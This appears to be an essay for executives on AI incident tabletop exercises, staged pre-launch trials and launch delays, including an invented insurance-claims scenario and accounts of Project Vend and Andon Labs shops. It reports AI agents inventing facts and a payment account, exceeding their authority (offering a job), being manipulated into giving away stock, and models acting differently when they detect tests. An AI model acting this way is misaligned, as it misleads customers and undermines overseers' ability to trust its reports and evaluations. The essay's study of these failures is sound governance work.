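*Test your scenario* (2026), from Australia's National AI Centre, is a kit for running a one-hour tabletop exercise with three to five people, one of whom acts as facilitator. Participants can be staff, executives, directors or a mixture. The kit has three scenarios: a customer chatbot starts giving misleading information, a recruitment tool prompts concerns about discrimination, and staff use AI to draft a grant application that turns out to contain inaccurate citations and claims.

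Participants see the scenario for the first time on the day. They spend ten minutes on the briefing, ten on a first discussion, thirty responding to injects (new developments in the scenario), and ten agreeing what to do next. The facilitator tells everyone that the aim is to find gaps in the company's systems, not to blame anyone. At the end, the group records up to three priority problems and one to three actions it could realistically take within a few months.

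The best part of the kit is probably its advice on handling vague answers. If a participant says the company would check its policy, the facilitator asks which policy, who owns it and where the company keeps it. These questions need no knowledge of AI, and they quickly expose a policy that exists only in somebody's memory. The guide also tells facilitators to steer the group away from technical detail. That keeps non-specialists involved, but it can go too far when the exercise involves an AI agent, because executives need to know whether anything enforces the agent's spending cap.

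The National Association of Corporate Directors, a US membership body, has published advice for boards. Brown (2026), in *The Board's Role in an AI Incident*, warns directors against treating an AI failure like a cyberattack. He expects people to ask why the board allowed the system to act as it did, and to care much less about how quickly the board responded. The association calls for written escalation thresholds and a named committee with enough authority and expertise to oversee incidents. It also recommends exercises to test the thresholds, the committee's decisions and the state of the company's records.

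Brown is right that AI failures can be harder to recognise. A cyberattack often locks files or shuts down a website, whereas an agent that wrongly refuses claims keeps running as usual, and its managers may even welcome the savings. But he underrates the need to respond quickly. At Knight Capital, people had good reason to ask why the software could trade without a limit and why nobody disconnected it for 45 minutes, and board exercises should cover both questions.

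### A two-hour exercise about refused claims

A company could adapt this invented exercise to its own systems. A home insurer lets an AI agent settle or refuse claims of up to €3,000 without approval. The agent decides 2,000 claims a week and refuses 300 of them. If the company switched it off, staff could handle only 1,200 claims a week, so the backlog would grow by 800 a week.

The players are the chief executive, the head of claims, the finance director and the head of compliance. The chair of the board's risk committee waits in another room and joins only if somebody calls. One facilitator runs the session and plays outsiders such as the vendor. Two observers take notes and say nothing.

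In the first 15 minutes, the players read a favourable quarterly report, a page on what the agent is allowed to do, and the company's escalation threshold. Under the threshold, the head of claims must tell the committee chair on the same day if more than 50 customers may have lost money because of an error. The facilitator then introduces four injects (new developments in the scenario). After each one, each player spends a minute writing down a decision before anyone speaks, so that the others don't simply adopt the chief executive's view.

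| Minute | Inject | Decision | What observers record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (Monday, 9 am) | Eleven customers complain that the agent refused burst-pipe claims as slow leaks, which their policies exclude. Staff check four and find three wrong. The vendor says the refusal rate is normal. | Pause the agent? | Minutes taken, who gave the order, and whether anyone suggested a partial pause |
| 35 (Monday, 4 pm) | Staff check a random 100 of the 1,000 burst-pipe claims refused since an update ten weeks ago. Eighteen refusals were wrong. The head of claims wants to check the rest before troubling the board. | Escalate? | Whether anyone compared the result with the threshold, and when somebody called the chair |
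| 55 (Tuesday, 10 am) | Compliance finds a letter assuring the regulator that a person reviews every refusal. Managers ended those reviews three months ago. A lawyer suggests waiting three weeks for final figures. | Tell the regulator? | Which facts the group checked, and whether it corrected the old assurance |
| 75 (Thursday, 9 am) | Twenty-five customers have now complained. One took out an expensive loan to repair her kitchen. The finance director proposes paying only those who complain. | Compensate whom, and for what? | Whether anyone spoke for customers who had not complained |

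In the first decision, the group can avoid both harming customers and creating a backlog, even though it seems to face a choice between the two. The agent could go on approving claims while staff decide the ones it would refuse. That would give staff about 300 claims a week, well within their capacity. Four checked complaints can't establish an error rate, but a partial pause causes little disruption and the company can reverse it the next day, so the group doesn't need much evidence to justify one.

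For the second decision, the group should use the sample to estimate how many customers lost money. If 18% of the 1,000 refusals were wrong, the number is about 180, with a 95% confidence interval of about 117 to 267. Even the low end is more than twice the threshold, so checking the remaining files would give a more exact number but is very unlikely to change whether the chair needs to know.

The third decision depends partly on the law, so a company should substitute its own regulator's reporting rules. Whatever those rules require for the errors, the insurer now knows that the letter is misleading. Robodebt's officials got into much deeper trouble by letting an investigator rely on incomplete information. The insurer could send a short notice that corrects the letter, gives the range of customers affected and promises a date for the full count. Waiting for certainty would leave the regulator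 with a false assurance for three more weeks.

The fourth decision needs some arithmetic. If the average claim is €1,200, paying the 25 people who complained costs €30,000 but leaves out about 155 others whom the agent wrongly refused. Checking the other 900 files at €60 each costs €54,000, and paying everyone wrongly refused costs about €216,000. The total is about €270,000, compared with €1.2 million for paying all 1,000 claims without checking. Checking every file looks like the best choice, though the company might pay obvious cases at once. The group also has to decide whether to cover the interest on the customer's loan, and what tests the agent must pass before it may refuse claims again.

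The last half hour is the debrief. Players read out the decisions they wrote down privately, the observers give their times, and the group discusses questions such as these:

- When did we first have enough information to act, and when did we act?
- Who could really have stopped the agent from refusing claims on Monday morning, and would they have dared to?
- What did we nearly tell the regulator without checking?
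- How would we have found the customers who never complained?
- Did anyone write down a doubt and then not say it?
- What will we change, who will do it, and by what date?

The company could run the exercise again with other executives and a different second inject, in which staff find only one wrong refusal in the 100. The vendor's reassurance then looks much more reasonable, and a group that shut the agent down completely has to explain a queue of 800 customers a week. A month later, an observer could telephone the manager on duty one evening, without warning, and ask them to go through the steps for withdrawing the agent's power to refuse. The call would take ten minutes and would be better evidence of whether the training had carried over to the job than a satisfaction form.

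### How well the exercises work

Most of the evidence comes from the people who run the exercises. The Intelligence Rising paper relies on its facilitators' reflections, which are useful for describing what players did but can't show whether they made better decisions afterwards. CSER says the team surveyed participants before and after games and that papers using the surveys would appear "shortly", but the team does not appear to have published the results. The surveys would mostly show changes in opinion anyway, since a questionnaire straight after a game can't measure what somebody does in a boardroom a year later.

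Commercial exercises are no better supported by evidence. A Harvard professor has endorsed Deloitte's *Enterprise Trust and AI Governance*, an interactive simulation for top executives and business students. Neither Deloitte nor Cambridge appears to have published evidence that participants later oversee AI better.

Researchers know slightly more about cybersecurity exercises, which use the same format. In *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education*, Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2026) drew lessons from 25 exercises with 743 participants, mostly undergraduates, using participants' questionnaires and discussions among eight instructors. They also mention an earlier project in which 90 decision-makers took part in ransomware exercises of 20 to 70 minutes and found them valuable but too short. These are reactions, the weakest of Kirkpatrick's four levels, though the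 complaint about length matches what the designers of Intelligence Rising found.

*Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues, 2026) went further by measuring performance. The researchers studied 23 teams (76 people, nearly all students) in five exercises of about 90 minutes in the Czech Republic and Estonia. Each team had up to 18 tasks, such as investigating a suspicious connection or advising a victim. The researchers rated the kind of thinking each task required on a six-step scale, from remembering facts, through applying a procedure and judging under uncertainty, to creating something new. They then rated the teams' emails on the same scale and measured the gap between the two ratings.

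Teams did better when their thinking matched the task. Each step of mismatch, up to a maximum of two, multiplied the odds of completing the task by 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.90). For example, if a perfectly matched team had a 70% chance of success, a team one step away would have about a 60% chance, and a team two steps away about 50%. However, the match and the level of thinking together explained only about 4% of the variation in results, and differences between the teams mattered more.

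The measure was also rough, because the researchers assigned the largest mismatch whenever a team sent no email about a task. That could exaggerate the effect, since a team that ignored a task would count as both mismatched and unsuccessful. It could also understate the effect, since teams completed some simple tasks, such as blocking an internet address, without emailing anyone. The results are correlations, so more capable teams may have both written better emails and finished more tasks. The researchers measured success within the exercise but did not test what anyone had learned.

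Borchers and colleagues still offer facilitators a sensible idea to try: they suggest helping teams think at the level a task requires rather than adding more complicated injects. In the insurance exercise, the decision about the regulator requires judgement under uncertainty, but executives may ask for more data instead, which is easier. The facilitator could tell them that they will learn nothing more today and ask what they will do.

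Researchers could test whether executive exercises work by randomly assigning some companies' management teams to a two-hour exercise and others to two hours of reading and discussion on the same subject. Six months later, they could give every team an unannounced drill and record whether the team escalated the problem at the threshold it had agreed on. If 60% of the reading teams and 80% of the exercise teams did so, the researchers would need about 80 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few universities could recruit 160 management teams, but a large consultancy or a financial regulator probably could.

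### Unrealistic scenarios, false confidence and built-in lessons

Invented incidents can be unrealistic in ways that make an exercise less useful. Vykopal and colleagues found that designers who did not find out what trainees needed tended to choose topics based on their own interests, and the resulting exercises worked technically but had little impact. The researchers recommend starting from incident reports and conversations with the people involved. An insurer that has had trouble with refused claims will learn more from the files on those claims than from a story about a rogue superintelligence.

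An exercise doesn't have to be realistic throughout, though. A group discussing the Australian chatbot may discover that nobody in the company can name the owner of its AI policy, which is a real gap even though Sam is fictional. The unrealistic pace is harder to defend, because everyone knows that an inject means something important has just happened, while in an ordinary week the eleven complaints would arrive among hundreds of other messages. A facilitator can partly correct for this by adding dull or irrelevant injects and noting which ones the group pursues.

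A successful exercise may also make people overconfident. No study of AI governance exercises seems to have measured this, but the concern is reasonable because in Sitzmann's analysis of simulation games, confidence rose more than knowledge did. Observers can easily check for overconfidence by asking each player, before the debrief, how long the group took to protect customers, and then reading out the actual time. An exercise that goes badly may be more useful than one that goes well, if the company fixes the problems and then repeats the exercise.

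Directors might also use an exercise mainly to protect themselves. A judge dismissed the suit against Boeing's directors over the 2024 door plug accident, and Boeing's lawyers said detailed records had helped protect them. A yearly entry in the minutes about an AI exercise would make a board look diligent even if nothing changed. Because attendance alone proves little, the board should record which problems the exercise exposed and when somebody fixed them.

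Designers can build in the lessons that participants then seem to discover, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Intelligence Rising gives its teams conflicting objectives, and CSER's stated aims include making transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible. The rules have therefore helped to cause any race that breaks out. The 43 games also share the same basic premise and probably many of the same facilitators, so they are weak evidence that real companies would behave the same way. The insurance exercise has the same fault, because its author decided that the agent was wrong and that early action would pay off.

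A facilitator should present Intelligence Rising as a way to raise questions, because it can help people imagine futures they would otherwise miss even if its forecasts are inaccurate. Including rivalry makes the game more realistic, since real AI companies do compete. The designers could learn more about the race between companies by changing the rules in half of the games, for instance by letting teams sign safety agreements that the facilitator enforces. If teams still neglected safety in those games, the designers' choice of rules would be a less convincing explanation for the neglect.

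## Trial runs before an AI system goes live

In a trial run, a company watches its own AI system fail, sometimes in ways that nobody would have written into a tabletop exercise, where the writer decides how the system fails. Executives also learn about these failures while they can still postpone the launch.

### Simulation, shadow running and a small live release

A company can test a purchasing agent in three stages. The first is a simulation, in which the agent deals with invented suppliers and money. The company can try things it would never risk for real, such as a price list with a misplaced decimal point, and can run a year of orders in an afternoon. But the simulation only includes problems its designers thought of.

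In shadow running, the agent receives the same requests as the clerks and records what it would order, while the clerks place the actual orders. Someone then compares the two sets of orders and works out who was right where they differ, since the clerk may have made the mistake. Shadow running works less well for long tasks. If the agent would have offered a supplier €9 and the clerk offered €8, the supplier replies to the clerk's offer, and nobody learns how the agent would have handled the rest of the negotiation.

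In a small live release, the agent spends real money under tight limits. It might place 200 orders a day, each under €500, with approved suppliers who accept cancellations. Software separate from the agent has to enforce those limits, because a small release doesn't protect the company if a single action can do unlimited damage, as one command did at PocketOS.

| Stage | What the executive should see | What the executive decides |
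|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The worst failures, and a list of situations nobody tested | Which faults the team must fix before the agent handles real requests |
| Shadow running | Real orders on which the agent and the clerks disagreed, picked by someone outside the project | Which orders the agent may place and which stay with the clerks |
| Small live release | Every serious failure, every time staff stepped in, and the result of a practice shutdown | Whether to expand the agent's authority, hold it or withdraw it |

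Before each stage begins, executives should write down the conditions for moving on to the next, because a team that has spent six months building an agent can usually find a reason to accept a disappointing result.

### Project Vend's first month

For about a month in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and was told to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy. It could search the web, keep notes, set prices and exchange messages with its customers, who were Anthropic employees. Its emails went to Andon Labs, which posed as the wholesaler without telling it.

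The shop lost money. The agent was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, and it refused orders for harmful items. But when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It also charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and the agent caused the shop's steepest loss by buying a large number and pricing them below cost.

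Customers also talked the agent into giving them discounts and free goods. One customer questioned why it offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount when almost all its customers worked at Anthropic. The agent agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

On 31 March the agent described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. It later claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to wear a blue blazer and a red tie while delivering products, and when employees questioned this, it sent many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then returned to normal. Anthropic could not explain what triggered the episode or why it ended.

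An executive who looked only at the shop's balance would have seen a modest loss and missed that, for a time, the agent told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. That mistake was worse than the loss, because in a larger business it could send a lot of customers' money to a stranger.

### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Vend* (December 2025), reports much better results. The shop expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic had switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and given the agent better tools. It still did not let the agent pay for purchases itself, so a person checked each one.

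Anthropic also added a second agent as the shop's chief executive, to set targets and make the first agent less generous. Discounts fell by about 80%. But the new agent approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which gave up the whole price instead of part of it. A manager who tracked only discounts would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

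Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many weaknesses. Executives should remember this when a vendor offers a second AI agent to supervise the first. The planted-error test for clerks would also work on the supervising agent, using errors the first agent is known to miss.

Anthropic found it more useful to make the agent follow a procedure. When a customer asked for a new product, the agent had to research the price and delivery time before replying. Prices went up and waits got longer, but the agent's promises became more realistic.

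It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the models, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same months. Its account still gives some clues:

| Problem in the first phase | What changed | Likely reason for the result |
|---|---|---|
| Selling below cost | The agent could always see what it had paid for an item | Mostly the better tool |
| Unrealistic prices and delivery times | The agent had to check both before replying | Mostly the procedure, helped by better search |
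| Unwise discounts | Firmer instructions, and customers who had tired of asking | Partly the instructions, partly the customers |
| Poor handling of ordinary sales | Newer models and better tools together | Impossible to separate |
| Accepting false or unlawful proposals | Newer models, but no new safeguards against manipulation | Still a serious problem |

A company could separate these effects by testing the old and new models with both the old and new procedures. The four results would help executives decide whether to pay for a better model or fix their own process. They would also give some idea of what might happen when the vendor replaces the model.

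The last problem in the table took several forms. An engineer proposed a contract fixing the price of onions for January delivery, and both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee mentioned a 1958 US law that bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, the shopkeeping agent offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was below California's minimum. Anthropic then handed the agent to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom for further testing, where reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

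### What a briefing would not have taught

A briefing could have told managers that language models invent facts and tend to go along with requests, and Anthropic's staff already knew this well. The trial showed them how those weaknesses played out in a particular business. For example, a correction made in conversation with the agent might not last a week, so managers shouldn't treat an agent's agreement as a fix. The trial also brought up onion contracts, a risk that probably no one would have listed for an office snack shop.

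After several months of the trial, Anthropic's employees had grown used to the shop and tried to trick the agent less often, so the company brought in the journalists. A manager could easily have mistaken the drop in attempts for proof that the agent had become hard to fool.

This account comes mostly from Anthropic, and nobody measured whether its managers made better decisions afterwards. Still, other companies can copy the method with little effort. For example, before approving an AI purchasing agent, a finance director could spend half an hour trying to persuade it to place an order that breaks the company's rules.

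### A shop with employees and a lease

Andon Labs has since run larger trials. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop with a three-year lease, and gave an agent called Luna a $100,000 budget. Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while staff greet customers and fill shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Andon Labs limited the risk to staff by employing them itself and guaranteeing their pay.

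In August, a worker at a San Francisco store managed by an AI agent lost their job after arriving late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent needed a reminder of the policy it had written. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) adds that the agent only recommended the dismissal, and people reviewed it and carried it out. Keeping that decision with people is a sensible limit for a trial, because a wrongful dismissal is much harder to reverse than a bad stock order.

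After five months, the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and sales were far below the cost of running the AI model, according to an SFGate article that Slashdot quotes. New shops with human managers often lose money too, and Andon Labs had no similar shop for comparison.

The staff also make it harder to judge the agent. One clerk said it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. He sometimes ignored an instruction to check something in the back because going would have left the sales floor unattended. Such judgement protects the business, but it can make an agent look more competent than it is. Executives therefore need both the final results and a count of how often staff ignored or corrected the agent.

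At Andon's café in Stockholm, the agent ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. The baristas put such purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf, according to Andon (quoted in Willison, 2026). The shelf was a joke, but it was also a record of failures that any visiting executive could read in a minute.

### The arithmetic of a go-live decision

Suppose a purchasing agent completes 300 trial orders without a serious failure, and the company wants it to handle 10,000 orders a day. By the 3/*n* rule from the car seat example, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. The rule comes from the chance of *n* trials without a failure, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ if the true rate is *p*. At a rate of 1%, the chance of 300 trials without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

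At 10,000 orders a day, a 1% failure rate would mean about 100 serious failures a day. The agent's actual rate may be far lower, but the trials can't prove it. An agent with a 0.1% failure rate, which would mean ten serious failures a day, would still get through 300 trials without one about 74% of the time.

To show with the same confidence that the agent would average no more than one serious failure a day, the company would need about 30,000 clean trials. If checking each order takes two minutes, that is 1,000 hours of work. The company can spread it out by letting each stage justify the size of the next:

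| Clean orders so far | Highest plausible failure rate | Orders a day in the next stage | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 in simulation | 1% | 200 | 2 |
| 3,000 in the first 15 days live | 0.1% | 2,000 | 2 |
| 30,000 in the next 15 days | 0.01% | 10,000 | 1 |

The agent reaches full volume after 30 days, and at every stage the results are consistent with at most about two failures a day. If the true failure rate were 1%, the company would have a 98% chance of seeing at least one failure within the first two days. The €500 cap would limit the cost of most mistakes.

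The plan works only if staff find the failures, and an order for an unsafe part might look fine for months. The company also has to restart the count after changing the model or its instructions, since the earlier trials were of a different system. If it raises the spending cap from €500 to €50,000, it won't learn much about how the agent buys machinery from thousands of successful orders for printer paper.

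### Why live use can differ from the trials

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If a vendor runs ten scenarios 30 times each, and the agent always does the same thing in the same scenario, the company has only ten independent trials. Ten trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 26%. An executive who sees "300 tests passed" should ask how many different situations they covered.

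The trials also have to resemble live use. A test in June won't include the rush before Christmas, and suppliers may behave differently once they discover that software is reading their emails. Anthropic's staff kept inventing new tricks as the old ones stopped working, and fraudsters have a much stronger motive to do so.

Some AI models also say during a test that they think they are being tested. The International AI Safety Report 2026 warns that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. If a model behaves better when its surroundings look artificial, more simulated trials won't fix the problem. Shadow running on real cases gives the model fewer clues, though it might still detect that its orders have no effect. The company therefore has to keep checking a random sample of the agent's work after launch, including work nobody has complained about.

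### Anthropic's delay and the pressure to launch

A trial is useful only if a bad result can change the launch date. Executives may have promised that date to customers or fear that a rival will launch first. Most executives in IBM's survey said they would go ahead, within limits, even if governance lagged. AI developers face the same pressure to launch on a larger scale.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which calls for the industry to slow down without stopping. He announced in it that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches people's intentions and values. According to ABC News' *Anthropic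 delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), no incident had prompted the decision, and Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models, its most advanced, until it improved the filters that detect misuse. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the filters "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The article describes the six-week delay as applying to a release, but it applies to training. The release pause is closer to the decision most executives face, because it withholds an existing system from customers until a particular safeguard is ready.

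Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial", since leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the training delay to change little. In the group's model, dangerous capabilities arrive a median of only two to three days later, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and so does much of the progress.

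Lifland sees more value in another of Anthropic's measures, an experimental 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. In the group's model, if Anthropic kept this up throughout the coming period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later. Both estimates depend on very uncertain assumptions about the future. The training delay could be worthwhile even without slowing progress much, if it makes the next model harder to steal.

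Executives who postpone a launch should ask what will be different when the delay ends. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 extra employees from building models to safety and security work. That move is better evidence of a serious effort than the length of the delay. But a promise to wait until the company is "satisfied" leaves a lot of room for judgement. A company launching a purchasing agent could make a firmer commitment by naming the test the agent has to pass and the person who will decide whether it has passed.

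Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, only 11 days after they started trading. One day's trading can't prove that investors welcomed the delay, but it gives executives a reason to be less certain that any postponement will lower a company's share price.

### The cost of waiting

Delay also has drawbacks, because people keep making mistakes in the meantime. In the car seat example, clerks got 0.5% of orders wrong and the agent got 0.2% wrong. With 20,000 orders a quarter, waiting another three months would mean about 60 more wrong orders and €80,000 in lost savings.

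More simulation may not teach the company much in those three months either. Andon Labs had already tested models on a simulated vending business before Project Vend, and Anthropic concluded that simulations "only get you so far". The real shop produced the onion contract and the invented payment account at little cost. The people taking part also knew it was an experiment, whereas a company's customers may not, and may object if they find out later.

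The argument for limited live use is strong when the company can reverse a mistake and pay for the damage, but weak for the harness buckle, where an error could injure a child before anyone noticed it. Only 200 of the 20,000 orders were for safety-critical parts. If the savings are similar across all orders, the company could leave those 200 to the clerks and still keep 99% of the savings by letting the agent handle the rest.
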